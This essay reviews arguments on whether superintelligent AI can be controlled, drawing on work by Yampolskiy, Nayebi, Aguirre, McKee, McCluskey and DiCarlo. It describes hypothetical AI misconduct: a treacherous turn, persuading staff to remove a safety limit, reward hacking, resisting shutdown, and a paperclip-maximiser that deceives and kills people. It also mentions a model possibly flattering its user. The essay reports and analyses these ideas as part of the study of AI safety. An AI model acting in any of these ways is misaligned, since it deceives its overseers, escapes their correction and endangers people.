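Suppose an AI of any kind proposes doses for a hospital's insulin pump, and a few lines of ordinary code sit between the AI and the pump. The code waits one second for a proposal and treats silence as zero. It replaces any number above 10 units with 10 and any number below zero with zero. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell which AI programs would ever propose more than 10 units. The hospital doesn't need one, because the pump can't deliver more than 10 whatever the AI proposes. The one-second limit handles programs that never stop.

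The example also shows that such a guarantee may be of little use, since ten units could kill a patient who needed two. The engineers proved something they could write down, which wasn't quite what the hospital wanted. Melo and colleagues propose a more general version of the limit, in which a "judge" program replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one, but they say the main difficulty is defining the judge. A clever enough AI might also persuade a nurse to remove the limit.

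Alfonseca and colleagues also set an unusually high standard for containment, requiring a strategy that blocks the machine when it would do harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. The problem is much easier without the second requirement, because a checker that blocks everything it can't show to be safe will never let a harmful program through, although it will block many harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They know that engineers formally verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. Yampolskiy similarly writes that "restricted intelligence can't outperform", but Deep Blue could make only legal moves and still beat the world champion. They may be right about problems as broad as epidemics or poverty, but this is a guess about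 engineering that no theorem supports.

### Who has to prove what?

Yampolskiy reports that he could find no academic publication devoted to whether the control problem can be solved. He puts the burden of proof on those who say it can, and he thinks the absence of a proof "speaks loudly" about the danger of creating superhuman intelligence.

The lack of a proof that superintelligence can be controlled does not prove that control is impossible. In his paper, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, as saying that a single counterexample would refute a claim of impossibility. Yudkowsky also notes that people use "impossible" to mean either that something has been mathematically proven impossible or "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he means the mathematical kind, but much of his evidence is a long collection of quotations about limits in other fields, which he admits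 he was "forced to cherry-pick."

Others quoted in the paper are more hopeful, though their views are also opinions, as Yampolskiy complains. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or proved impossible, so early failures are weak evidence. Tobias Baumann points out that only one of many approaches has to work, and puts the chance of success at about 80%.

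The computer scientist Richard Lipton, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests a better use for impossibility proofs. If someone proves that no method of type X can solve a problem, researchers should look carefully at methods outside X. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this for corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi first proves that no AI that maximizes a single reward can satisfy all the usual conditions for corrigibility in every situation, including those where it can tamper with the reward. He then gives the AI five goals in strict order of priority: to defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do its job. In a simplified game with one human and one off switch, the best strategy for such an AI is always to wait for the human.

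This is a counterexample to the idea that an AI must resist its off switch, but only in a theoretical model. A real system would have to learn the five goals from data, and the guarantee weakens as learning errors grow. Nayebi regards learning the goals accurately as an ordinary machine-learning problem, though Yampolskiy could reasonably reply that it is most of the control problem.

The burden of proof depends on what someone is trying to justify. Anyone who says that controlling a superintelligence is impossible has to show it, and so does anyone who says it is possible. But anyone who wants to build one has to show that it is safe. A drug company can't sell a new drug on the grounds that nobody has proved it dangerous, and the builders of a superintelligence would be exposing far more people to risk. So Yampolskiy has a strong case against building one now, even without proving that nobody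 will ever learn to control it.

### How many mistakes would be fatal?

Yampolskiy also argues that a narrow AI faces a finite number of choices, so its makers could in theory correct every bad one. An AGI, in his view, faces infinitely many, so however many problems people fix, infinitely many will remain.

One proof can cover every possible input to a program that adds two whole numbers of any length, even though there are infinitely many. So an infinite number of inputs isn't the difficulty here. A more useful question is how often a system would fail and what would happen when it did.

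An AI that makes a billion decisions a day and gets one in a million wrong makes 1,000 mistakes a day, or about one every 86 seconds. If each mistake could end humanity, people would be unlikely to survive the first few minutes. The risk would be much lower if nearly all the mistakes were as minor as a misdirected parcel. The table assumes that mistakes are independent of one another.

| Share of mistakes that end humanity | Expected number of these per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
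|---|---|---|
| All of them | 365,000 | Practically 100% |
| One in a million | 0.365 | About 31% |
| One in a billion | 0.000365 | About 0.04% |

So the failure rate alone doesn't show whether superintelligence can be controlled. Such failures are fatal only if nobody can catch or undo them in time. Yampolskiy assumes this when he says that people will get only one chance to solve the hardest version of the problem.

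He could argue more convincingly that a superintelligence's worst failures might not be random. A dishonest accountant waits to steal until the auditor is away. Yampolskiy mentions what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If that happened, people would learn very little from a low failure rate in testing, and several safeguards might fail together. But this danger comes from the AI's goals, so it would exist even if the system made only ten decisions a day.

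### Safety with a proof or a number

Other researchers accept that certainty isn't possible and look for the best guarantees they can get. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets out a programme for giving AI quantified assurances like those engineers give for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee *given specified assumptions*, and says that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave. This second point is close to the claim that AI can't be controlled with known methods.

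In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes using neural networks to write ordinary programs, along with proofs that the programs do what they should. People would then run the programs without having to trust the network that wrote them. In Tegmark's tests, this worked for 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on formally checking agents' plans and finds no approach that does all of the following: catch every bad plan, pass every good one, handle large problems, capture what the rules mean and keep the agent useful. Language models that turn instructions into formal rules usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, so a dangerous plan can pass the check. *When the World Is the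 Test Suite* (2026) points out that, for robots, a guarantee also depends on someone's model of the system.

Researchers are also working on systems that keep changing after testing. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a research plan for agents that would check their picture of the world against a formal specification while they learn, and gather more data when the safety margin gets too small.

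Yampolskiy raises several objections to the hope for provable safety. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer, whereas real computers obey laws of physics that scientists may revise. He also warns that every safety mechanism gives attackers a new target, so a badly made shutdown mechanism could become a back door. He thinks the best people will get is a probabilistic proof that a system obeys some fixed constraints, which is "far from 'safe'" when the system can meet any situation.

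The point about physics is weak because new physics rarely changes what existing machines do. His point about fixed constraints is much stronger, and the 2026 survey supports it. But it doesn't settle whether people could find constraints good enough to prevent catastrophe, even if they couldn't describe everything they want.

Yampolskiy's paper also quotes Dustin Juliano's argument that even if someone builds an AI and proves it safe, someone else can copy it, strip out the safety features and distribute the result. Stopping people from building uncontrolled systems is a serious problem, but it doesn't show that a controlled one can't exist.

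### Aguirre's *Control Inversion*

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar conclusion but relies less on impossibility proofs. His *Control Inversion* (2025) says that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. It argues that people would lose any contest with a superintelligence, that even a friendly one would be too fast and complex for them to direct, and that competition is pushing developers to hand over control anyway. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed, so that nearly a year passes at the company during each working week the executive lives through. Even with loyal staff, the executive might not be running the company. This is more convincing than the "Disobey!" paradox because it describes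 how people could lose control without the AI ever breaking a rule. Aguirre also claims less than Yampolskiy does. He allows that people might in theory control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified parts and expanded its abilities gradually, although this would require an almost complete reversal of how companies now work.

### Yampolskiy's probability of doom

People in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine this chance, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

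Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity is among the highest anyone has given, but news reports differ on the figure. Fridman introduced him on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2024 as someone who puts the chance at almost 100%. Business Insider reported his figure from that interview as 99.9% within the next hundred years. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999%, which would leave humanity one chance in a hundred million rather than one in a thousand. He told Courthouse News only that catastrophe was not guaranteed "but very likely".

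Other estimates are far lower. Business Insider mentions a study of 2,700 AI researchers that put the chance of human extinction at 5%, and TechRadar says Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts his p(doom) below 0.01%.

According to Business Insider, Yampolskiy said that the outcome depends on whether people can create highly complex software with zero bugs in the next hundred years. They almost certainly can't, but to conclude that a bug would lead to extinction, he also has to assume that a single failure is fatal. Even a complete loss of control would not guarantee extinction, and Yampolskiy himself writes in the 2020 paper that it "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". So his case for uncontrollability, even if accepted in full, doesn't by itself justify the 99.9% figure.

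### What he thinks people should do

In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Yampolskiy says that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. He wants AI systems to have "undo" options and to be limitable, transparent and easy to understand. He also wants people to classify systems as controllable or uncontrollable, and to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. The 2020 paper suggests using many narrow AIs together in place of one general system. He has kept to this view. The Singju Post (2026) introduces its transcript of an April interview by describing him as urging a turn to narrow AI.

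If nobody can ever verify a proof with complete certainty, as he argues, then nobody can meet his demand for proof, and it amounts to a permanent ban. He may accept that. Otherwise he needs a standard that someone could meet. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), defines a guarantee as a numerical probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. Regulators would then have to decide what probability of disaster is low enough to accept.

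Yampolskiy also wants more money for safety research, which sounds odd because he thinks the field's ultimate goal is impossible. If he is right, money spent trying to build a fully controlled superintelligence is wasted. It might even do harm by encouraging companies to go ahead because they believe a solution is coming.

But a lot of research would still be worth funding. People will go on using AI systems well short of superintelligence, and making those safer is valuable even if the methods eventually stop working. Yampolskiy's classification is useful only if somebody finds out where controllable systems end and uncontrollable ones begin. A rigorous proof of impossibility would also help because, as Christiano says in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, it would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems. And Yampolskiy could be wrong, so the research might find the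 design he says doesn't exist.

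## How does McKee argue for danger without claiming proof?

In *Uncontrollable* (2023), Darren McKee only has to show that people might not find a safe design for superintelligence in time, and that the result could be terrible. His argument is much harder to refute than Yampolskiy's, which requires showing that no safe design exists.

McKee spreads the argument over a whole book and several interviews, but it comes down to this:

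1. AI capabilities are increasing rapidly, and a superintelligence could arrive within a few decades or much sooner.
2. People may fail to align such a system, and may then be unable to stop it.
3. If so, the harm could be extreme, up to and including human extinction.
4. Nobody knows how likely this is or when it might happen, but the chance isn't negligible.
5. Societies usually take years or decades to organize themselves against a new danger.
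6. So the prudent thing is to start now.

None of these steps requires control to be impossible, or even that people will probably fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds a superintelligence, a 50% chance that it is misaligned if they do, a 50% chance that people then can't stop it, and a 50% chance that it goes on to kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of extinction.

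The numbers are only an illustration, but McKee thinks of the danger as several failures that have to happen together. In a 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined*, he told host Spencer Greenberg that solving any one of the major problems would go a long way towards solving the others. For instance, misalignment would matter much less if people could reliably stop a misaligned system.

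According to a review in The Charlatan, Carleton University's student newspaper, McKee's book puts the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10% if people ignore the experts' risk assessments. With about eight billion people alive, lowering that chance from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives in expectation. If the true chance were only 1%, lowering it to 0.9% would still save eight million. So McKee doesn't need the 10% figure to be accurate, as long as the true chance isn't tiny.

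McKee does need some reason to think the risk isn't tiny, or the same argument would oblige people to prepare for every imaginable disaster. He relies on surveys of AI researchers, the opinions of leading figures and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected AGI by about 2030. He told Greenberg that none of these is definitive and that "everyone is kind of guessing." They are also less independent than they look, because forecasters read the surveys and researchers listen to the leading figures. Still, they make it hard to be confident that the danger is negligible, which is all his argument requires.

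### Why not wait and see?

McKee thinks it is a mistake to put the question off because of this much uncertainty, as many people do. "Uncertainty isn't a justification for complacency," he told the host, Gus Docker, in *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence*, a December 2023 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute. He said that people who claim not to know when superintelligence will arrive should take their own words seriously, because "we don't know" includes the possibility that it will arrive in two years.

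McKee also argues that nobody can be neutral about AI risk, because a person who has no opinion and does nothing ends up supporting the same policy as someone who is sure there is no risk. Greenberg replied that people have limited attention and have to go with the default on most issues. McKee accepted this, and it weakens his argument, since one could make the same argument to anyone who isn't working on asteroids or antibiotic resistance. His argument is more convincing for governments, which can look into several dangers at once.

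McKee's favourite example of an overlooked danger is Covid-19. He says *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, published in late 2019, didn't mention a pandemic. Epidemiologists had been warning for years that one would come eventually. The example shows that well-informed people can miss something enormous three months away. But experts have also warned of disasters that never came, so it doesn't prove that any particular warning is right.

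The time needed to prepare matters more. McKee thinks it could take ten or twenty years to deal with a problem like this one. If that's right, and superintelligence is ten years away, people are already late. If it is thirty years away, they could wait for a while, but they don't know which is the case.

### Cookies, pizza and phones

McKee wrote the book for people with no background in science. Its three parts cover intelligence and how AI systems work, the dangers of superintelligence, and what societies and individual readers can do. Each chapter ends with a list of key messages. McKee does not name the "orthogonality thesis" or Bayesian probability, and he explains probability using the weather forecast.

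McKee planned the chapters around the points where people get stuck when they argue about AI, which he found often had little to do with computers. Someone may doubt that a superintelligence could be dangerous because they underrate what intelligence can do, so the book begins with intelligence and leaves AI for later. He points out that only humans can bake cookies, a seemingly trivial achievement that depends on farming, ovens and accumulated knowledge.

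Some of McKee's analogies explain alignment. In one, a person expecting guests runs out of time to tidy and stuffs everything into a closet, so the room looks clean but isn't. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for. McKee also mentions a program that was supposed to avoid losing at Tetris and paused the game forever. To illustrate the question of whose values an AI should have, he asks readers to imagine four people trying to order a pizza.

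McKee uses the smartphone to illustrate how people could lose control of AI. People chose their phones and benefit greatly from them, but they can't easily live without one, refuse the user agreements or stop the manufacturer from changing the software. He expects people to hand over control to AI in the same way, willingly and because it's useful, until they can't take it back without enormous losses. He uses the internet to answer readers who ask why people couldn't switch a dangerous AI off. The internet has no off switch, hospitals and businesses depend on it, and anyone who built a switch would be giving terrorists an ideal target.

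The phone illustrates dependence well but is a poor example of AI escaping control, because the control users lose goes to phone companies, which are run by people. Greenberg similarly objected to the internet comparison because the internet doesn't try to stop anyone from shutting it down, whereas an AI with its own goals might. McKee agreed and described his analogies as "mental stepping stones". This difference helps his argument, since it would make AI harder to shut down than the internet.

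McKee sets aside questions that he thinks readers don't need to settle. He gives consciousness about a paragraph, because a virus can do a lot of harm without being conscious. He treats goals the same way. A flu virus doesn't want to spread, but people trying to avoid it do well to act as if it did. When Docker pointed out that the common cold does great harm without any intelligence, McKee replied that intelligence isn't necessary for harm but allows much more of it, since something intelligent could design a worse virus.

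### How intelligent is superintelligent, and how soon?

McKee defines AGI as a computer system that does intellectual tasks as well as an average coworker. He chose this definition because most people first wonder whether AI could replace them at work. His definitions of superintelligence are less consistent. Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on the Bayesian Investor blog in *Uncontrollable* (2025), found two: "more intelligent than most of us" and, later in the book, a system that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above".

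Both are weaker than the usual definition, and the first is far too weak for McKee's purposes. Many millions of people are more intelligent than most of us, and none of them could take over the world. The second is more demanding than it looks, because no human being is an expert in everything. A system that was expert in everything and worked a thousand times faster than a person might well be dangerous, even if it never had an idea that the best human minds couldn't have. McKee expects such systems to be very fast, and he told Docker that something a thousand times faster than an average coworker wouldn't really be an average coworker any more.

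McCluskey thinks McKee makes it clear enough that he means a system that might destroy the world. But a looser definition makes step 1 of the argument easier to defend and step 3 harder. A system that is merely cleverer than most people will arrive sooner than one that can overpower humanity, so readers need to be sure that McKee's dates refer to the more powerful system.

McKee's dates also vary. At the start of the book he predicts superintelligence in ten years. After giving the "expert level" definition, he says it might take ten years or thirty, which would be 2033 or 2053 counting from publication. He was more careful in the interview with Docker, where he called superintelligence within ten years "entirely plausible" and declined to put a percentage on it. McCluskey didn't mind the inconsistency, because it reflected the experts' uncertainty.

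### Asimov's laws and the surgeon

McKee's main illustration of the alignment problem comes from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots have to follow three laws, which go roughly like this:

- *First Law*: don't hurt people, and don't stand by while they come to harm.
- *Second Law*: do what people tell you, unless it would break the First Law.
- *Third Law*: protect yourself, unless it would break the other two.

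McKee gives Asimov's sensible-sounding laws of robotics a short chapter of their own before the main chapter on alignment, to show that simple rules don't work. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* points out that Asimov invented the laws to drive his plots, which are nearly always about robots that follow the laws and still go astray.

He asks whether a robot that must not hurt people could perform surgery. To remove a tumour, a surgeon has to injure the patient by cutting them open. Read literally, the first half of the First Law forbids the operation, but the second half requires it because the patient will come to harm without it. A risky operation is even harder to judge. Docker added that if "harm" includes any chance of harm, the robot can't do anything.

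McKee then turns to the First Law's ban on standing by while a human comes to harm. Most people think that drowning someone is worse than failing to rescue them, but the law treats the two alike. People are dying of poverty now, so a robot that obeyed the law would have to try to help them, whatever its owner had bought it for.

McCluskey thinks the surgery example is out of date. Five years before the review, McCluskey had worried that engineers would have to program something like the Three Laws into machines too stupid to understand them. But McCluskey says that by January 2025 some AI systems understood the laws better than 90% of people do, and their makers could still change their goals, at least in part. Such a system can recognize that a surgeon is allowed to cut. McCluskey also objects to McKee's statement that the laws "are not even remotely viable", and thinks they are close enough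 to viable that people would be tempted to use them.

This is a good criticism of the example, but McKee could reply that someone can understand a rule and still break it, as burglars do. He doesn't answer the review directly in his forum comments or interviews, but Docker had already asked him in 2023 whether language models make alignment easier, since they seem to know so much about human values. McKee said "maybe". He then imagined an AI that had studied everything people have written about ethics and told them what their own principles required, and people replying that they didn't want to do it.

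McCluskey also still has some doubts of this sort. Engineers train language models to predict the next word, and it isn't clear how completely they can replace that goal with obedience to a set of laws. Telling a model to follow the Three Laws adds one more pressure to several that already conflict, and AI companies may not care enough to resolve the conflicts.

The First Law's ban on standing by is a more serious problem, because better understanding doesn't remove it. McCluskey thinks McKee explains this problem almost adequately, and adds that a machine that obeyed the First Law would move most of the world's resources from things like beer and skiing to curing cancer and depression. McCluskey discussed this with the AI model Claude and persuaded it to predict that well over 90% of rich countries' GDP would go to reducing harm, but wondered whether Claude was just saying what its user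 wanted to hear. Such a machine would understand its rule correctly, but would follow it more thoroughly than the people who gave it the rule wanted.

McCluskey would put obeying orders above preventing harm. This would let people keep their beer, but also let a malicious owner order the machine to hurt someone. McKee counts deliberate misuse among the main dangers of AI, so this would probably not satisfy him. The exchange supports McKee's claim that simple rules fail, even though his best-known example no longer works very well.

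### From misalignment to extinction

McCluskey calls the book "by far the best introduction" for newcomers and found nothing in it clearly out of date after fourteen months. McCluskey's complaints, mostly about overconfidence, take perhaps 10% off its value compared with an ideal book. But one complaint, that McKee "doesn't quite explain how misalignment implies extinction", damages the argument more than that figure suggests. A reader who relied on McKee alone might expect a future like the film *WALL-E*, in which machines keep people safe and comfortable in lives that don't amount to much.

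McKee told Writers N Authors, a book website, that AI could do serious harm by accident, through misuse by bad actors, or by seeking power for itself. Someone could use AI to make a biological weapon and kill a great many people, but a person would still be directing the machine. Power-seeking is closer to what the book's title describes. McKee borrows Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running. He expects very intelligent systems to behave this way by default, though he didn't think the models of 2023 were doing so to any worrying degree.

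This explains why a machine might resist being switched off, but not why it would kill everyone. McKee could add, as other writers do, that killing everyone is the machine's surest protection against being switched off, or that it might use up things people need to live. But he is wary of detailed stories about how this would happen, because each added detail makes a story less likely to be true and gives sceptics something else to dispute. He prefers to compare the situation to playing the best chess program, where you know you'll lose but can't say how. But the comparison assumes that the AI is playing against us, which is what McCluskey wanted him to explain.

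McCluskey mostly forgives the gap because few near-term decisions depend on whether AI would treat people like pets or the way humans treated the Neanderthals. This seems too generous. If the worst likely outcome is a dull life in perfect health, some people will gladly take the risk, and McCluskey admits to being tempted by a world run on the First Law if it meant no more painful cancers. The case for making large sacrifices to avoid the danger depends on extinction, or something nearly as bad, being a real possibility.

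After rethinking alignment in light of recent AI systems, McCluskey lowered the estimated chance of extinction this century from 15% to 12% and raised the chance of a safe but disappointing future to 10%. Even a 12% chance of extinction is enough to satisfy step 4.

On the loss of control, McCluskey largely sides with McKee. Armies that keep humans in the loop will react too slowly against more automated ones. Someone who expects to die in a few years may think even a 1% chance of living centuries longer is worth a lot of risk. McKee needs only a presumption of danger, and McCluskey says the analysis here is more than enough to create one, though it isn't quite conclusive.

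The Charlatan's reviewer had fewer doubts, calling the developments in the book "genuinely terrifying" and praising the clear explanations, but found the key messages at the ends of the chapters repetitive. The reviewer also asked whether the benefits of AI are worth a 10% chance of extinction, the question McKee wants readers to ask.

### A moonshot for safe AI

McKee proposes a crash programme, modelled on the Apollo moon landings, to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade". He wants every policy to meet three conditions. Outsiders must be able to verify what AI companies say about themselves, the rules must be able to change as quickly as the technology, and there must be several layers of protection, because any one may fail. He then offers eight proposals as a starting point for people who may disagree about everything else.

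McKee thinks liability is one proposal that could win wide support. If companies, and sometimes individuals, had to pay for the harm their systems do, they would have a reason to be careful. McCluskey considers this one of the safer ideas but warns that if it slowed American companies enough, the most powerful systems might come from countries with weaker courts. Liability also works badly against human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

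McKee would also require companies to label AI content, which McCluskey thinks is the least impressive of the policies. It would catch a lot of amateur deepfakes, but professional propagandists and a misaligned superintelligence would ignore the law. It does more for people who worry about present-day deception, whom McKee wants as allies.

McKee's case for tracking advanced computer chips is more closely connected to superintelligence. AI progress depends on data, talented people and computing power. Data is everywhere, and he doesn't want governments telling researchers where they may work. But chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, so governments could track the largest buyers without burdening ordinary businesses.

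McKee also wants independent audits, with safety checks before training as well as before release. He suggested to Greenberg that before training a new model, companies should write down what they expect it to be able to do. If a company's predictions kept turning out wrong, that would show it doesn't understand what it is building, and regulators could give it less freedom. Greenberg worried that a model might suddenly become so much more capable that the old tests stopped working, and McKee agreed that this was a primary concern. A run of smaller prediction errors might give some warning of such a jump, though recording predictions wouldn't prevent it.

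The last major proposal is public money for safety research, which McCluskey thinks is the proposal most connected to creating a safe superintelligence. McKee says people developing AI outnumber safety researchers by about a hundred to one.

McCluskey's main objection is to the comparison with Apollo. NASA hired rocket scientists who had already proved their expertise. Many people believe they know how to make AI safe, but they disagree about which methods are promising, and McKee has no plan for deciding whom to trust. McCluskey suspects that researchers have already found a few strategies that would work, but that the arguments for them are too weak to convince most of their colleagues. To McCluskey, the policies sound like ways of getting people to think 10% more carefully before carrying on much as they were, rather than like the NASA of the 1960s.

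Docker had raised the same difficulty in 2023, asking how a funder should choose between research proposals. McKee said he had no specifics and would defer to people who had worked in the field for several years. That doesn't answer McCluskey, since those are the people who disagree. McKee could say that when experts disagree, a sensible funder supports several rival approaches and sees which ones succeed, as a lot of science does. But this is easier with rockets, which fail visibly on the launch pad, than with a superintelligence that might behave well until it was too late to correct. McCluskey wanted to condemn the whole section as a serious flaw in the book but concluded that it was uncomfortably close to an accurate picture of the leading safety plans.

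Another reader thought McKee should have gone further. *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, a forum post offering the book free to newcomers, includes a review that highly recommends it but finds the ending a little disappointing. McKee is hopeful because the future is uncertain and because despair makes people less likely to find a solution. The second is a good reason to keep working, but not evidence that the work will succeed. The reviewer would prefer a worldwide moratorium on AGI and notes that McKee "stops short of saying we need to shut it all down".

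McKee explained in a later forum comment that he thought it a better strategy to argue for something desirable, safe AI innovation, than against AI development. He added that strict enough safety requirements might slow or restrict development anyway. The reviewer had also thought that strong rules on liability and testing could amount to a moratorium in practice. If nobody can meet the requirements, McKee's programme would have much the same effect as a ban until someone does.

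## How do DiCarlo and Barrat make the case from ethics and from reporting?

Christopher DiCarlo and James Barrat agree with McKee that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but both are more confident that one is coming. In *Building a God* (2025), DiCarlo, a philosopher who teaches ethics and critical thinking, asks what people ought to do about such a machine. Barrat, a documentary maker, draws on interviews with people who study and build AI in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

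### Writing the rules for a god

DiCarlo told the interviewer Scott Douglas Jacobsen that in the 1990s he planned to build the kind of machine he now warns about, a supercomputer that would draw better inferences than people can. He reasoned that people build telescopes to see farther, so they could also build a big brain to think better. He hoped it would cure cancer and work out what to do about climate change, but he never found the money or the political support. ChatGPT later convinced him that such a machine was about four years away rather than forty.

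DiCarlo uses "god" to mean a machine that can answer people's questions and see connections no human has seen. The comparison is mainly about who makes the rules, since people have to write this god's commandments instead of receiving them, as they do in the old stories. DiCarlo asks whether humans are ready to be "number 2".

This is a good way to show readers with no interest in computers that somebody has to choose the rules. But calling the machine a "god" assumes that nobody could overpower it, which the argument needs to show. A machine needs electricity, chips and cooling, and whether a superintelligence could stop people from cutting these off is a large part of the dispute.

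DiCarlo describes a more modest alternative, which he calls "AGI angels". One might plan the best possible trip to California but be unable to do anything else. He worries that people won't be satisfied with these, because somebody will eventually want one machine that does everything. He also suspects that the heads of the big technology companies each believe they can control such a machine. He therefore expects competition and ambition to push people towards a dangerous design even if a safe one exists.

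For the commandments, he suggests looking for a principle that all ethical systems share, such as the golden rule. He argues that a machine wouldn't want to harm itself, so it shouldn't harm others. But the golden rule works among people because they want roughly the same things. A machine that didn't mind being switched off could follow the rule and still kill people.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer found DiCarlo's criticisms of other people's proposals sound but complained that he offers nothing better. The reviewer called the book a "scattered treatise", objecting that a chapter on basic ethics and critical thinking, with sections on cultural relativism and Thomas Hobbes, almost loses sight of AI, and that long quotations on nearly every page make the book feel like a collection of other authors' thoughts.

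DiCarlo included that chapter deliberately. He told Jacobsen that half the book is about what readers can do, starting with learning to build an argument, notice their own biases and connect their opinions to an ethical theory. That might suit readers of *The Journal of Values-Based Leadership*, where Carl Lee Tolbert (2025) reviewed the book. But someone could learn all of this and still not know what instructions to give an AI.

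### Why DiCarlo says "when" and not "if"

The publisher's description, as quoted by the bookshop Better Read, says that superhuman AI is inevitable "given enough computing power, data, and time". DiCarlo's evidence is mostly the history of AI. People said that a computer would never be very good at chess, then that it would never win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, then that Go was too hard, and they were wrong each time. DiCarlo grants that several AI booms were followed by "winters", when progress and money dried up, but he sees an upward trend across the decades. He told Jacobsen that forecasts put AGI two to ten years away.

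DiCarlo is less sure how it will happen. Some researchers expect that bigger models with more data and energy will be enough. Others think a machine needs a body, because it can't think like a human without moving around in the world. A third group would connect a thousand separate systems so that they all share what any one of them learns. He says nobody knows which of these groups is right.

DiCarlo can reasonably be surer that superintelligence will arrive than of how it will arrive, but "given enough time" makes his prediction almost impossible to get wrong. Even someone who expects superintelligence in the year 2300 would agree with it. His case for urgency therefore depends on the estimate of two to ten years, because the date matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to do now. Yet he also repeats a point he credits to the writer Sam Harris, that the date hardly matters because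 the machine is coming anyway.

The word "inevitable" also fits badly with DiCarlo's wish for an authority that could stop a dangerous project. He can resolve this by treating the prediction as conditional, which he more or less does when he says that AGI will arrive *if* progress continues as it has.

### Does DiCarlo explain how people would lose control?

According to Publishers Weekly, DiCarlo warns that an AGI might gain consciousness and disobey its ethical commands "by means unspecified". This criticism is serious because a warning about disobedience isn't much use without an explanation of how it would happen.

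DiCarlo argues by analogy with evolution that machines might become conscious. Human beings are biological machines whose distant ancestors had smaller brains and lacked the consciousness people have now. That consciousness emerged gradually, so it might emerge in other machines too. The analogy makes machine consciousness conceivable, but it doesn't explain what would produce consciousness in a computer or how anyone would recognize it. Nor would a conscious machine necessarily rebel, since plenty of conscious beings do what they are told.

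DiCarlo also describes a route to disaster that doesn't require consciousness. He told Jacobsen about an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which Rick leaves his granddaughter Summer in a spaceship and orders the ship to keep her safe. When a man bangs on the ship, it kills him. Summer tells it not to do that again, so it paralyses the next man instead. The ship obeys every order, but it does harm that nobody had thought to forbid.

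The story illustrates bad alignment very well, but it doesn't show a loss of control, because the ship stopped killing people when Summer told it to. If she had kept correcting it, it might eventually have just asked visitors to go away, though visitors would have been harmed in the meantime.

For control to fail, the machine has to resist correction. DiCarlo takes his example of such resistance from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only job is to make paperclips. When it runs out of raw materials, it turns to human bodies, which contain some. People would object, so it deceives them and eventually kills them, but only because they are in the way of its goal.

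DiCarlo then explains how a machine might gain the ability to win. For most of the history of life, natural selection determined which traits survived. Then people bred plants and animals for the traits they liked. DiCarlo thinks the next stage is "technoselection", in which machines decide how to improve their own successors. A giraffe can't choose to have longer-necked children, but an AI could make that kind of choice, and without waiting for generations. By the time people thought of turning it off, it would already have worked out how to stop them.

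DiCarlo describes the same mechanism that Barrat's book is about. The consciousness argument mostly obscures it, because it suggests that people are safe as long as the machine isn't self-aware, even though the paperclip machine would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing.

### Is AI more important than nuclear war?

DiCarlo ranks the control of AI above climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger, a ranking that Publishers Weekly calls hyperbole. He also told Jacobsen that nothing is more important to worry about right now. Based on a combination of other people's forecasts, he estimates a 5 to 20% likelihood of "harm to humankind".

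If DiCarlo's 5% refers to extinction, his ranking is defensible, since a 5% chance of eight billion deaths comes to 400 million deaths in expectation. But he also describes the 5% as the chance that "some nasty stuff" could occur. That could mean a week-long blackout, which isn't worse than nuclear war. He would also have to compare how much good people could do by working on each problem, since another year's work doesn't always help most on the biggest danger.

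### An atomic energy agency for AI

DiCarlo's main remedy is international oversight. In the 1990s he drafted an accord for the United Nations or some independent body. It would require everyone to register what they were building and where, and to be open about it. It would also set up an authority that could punish offenders and "pull the plug" on projects that went too far. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, DiCarlo asks in the book whether the world needs a UN charter or an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The podcaster Mitch Joel describes the proposal as a kind of Geneva Conventions for AI, "or something akin to the IAEA".

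The Geneva Conventions set rules for how armies behave and mostly leave it to governments to punish their own soldiers, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors. The registration and enforcement DiCarlo wants are closer to the IAEA's approach, but he wants a body with more power than the IAEA has.

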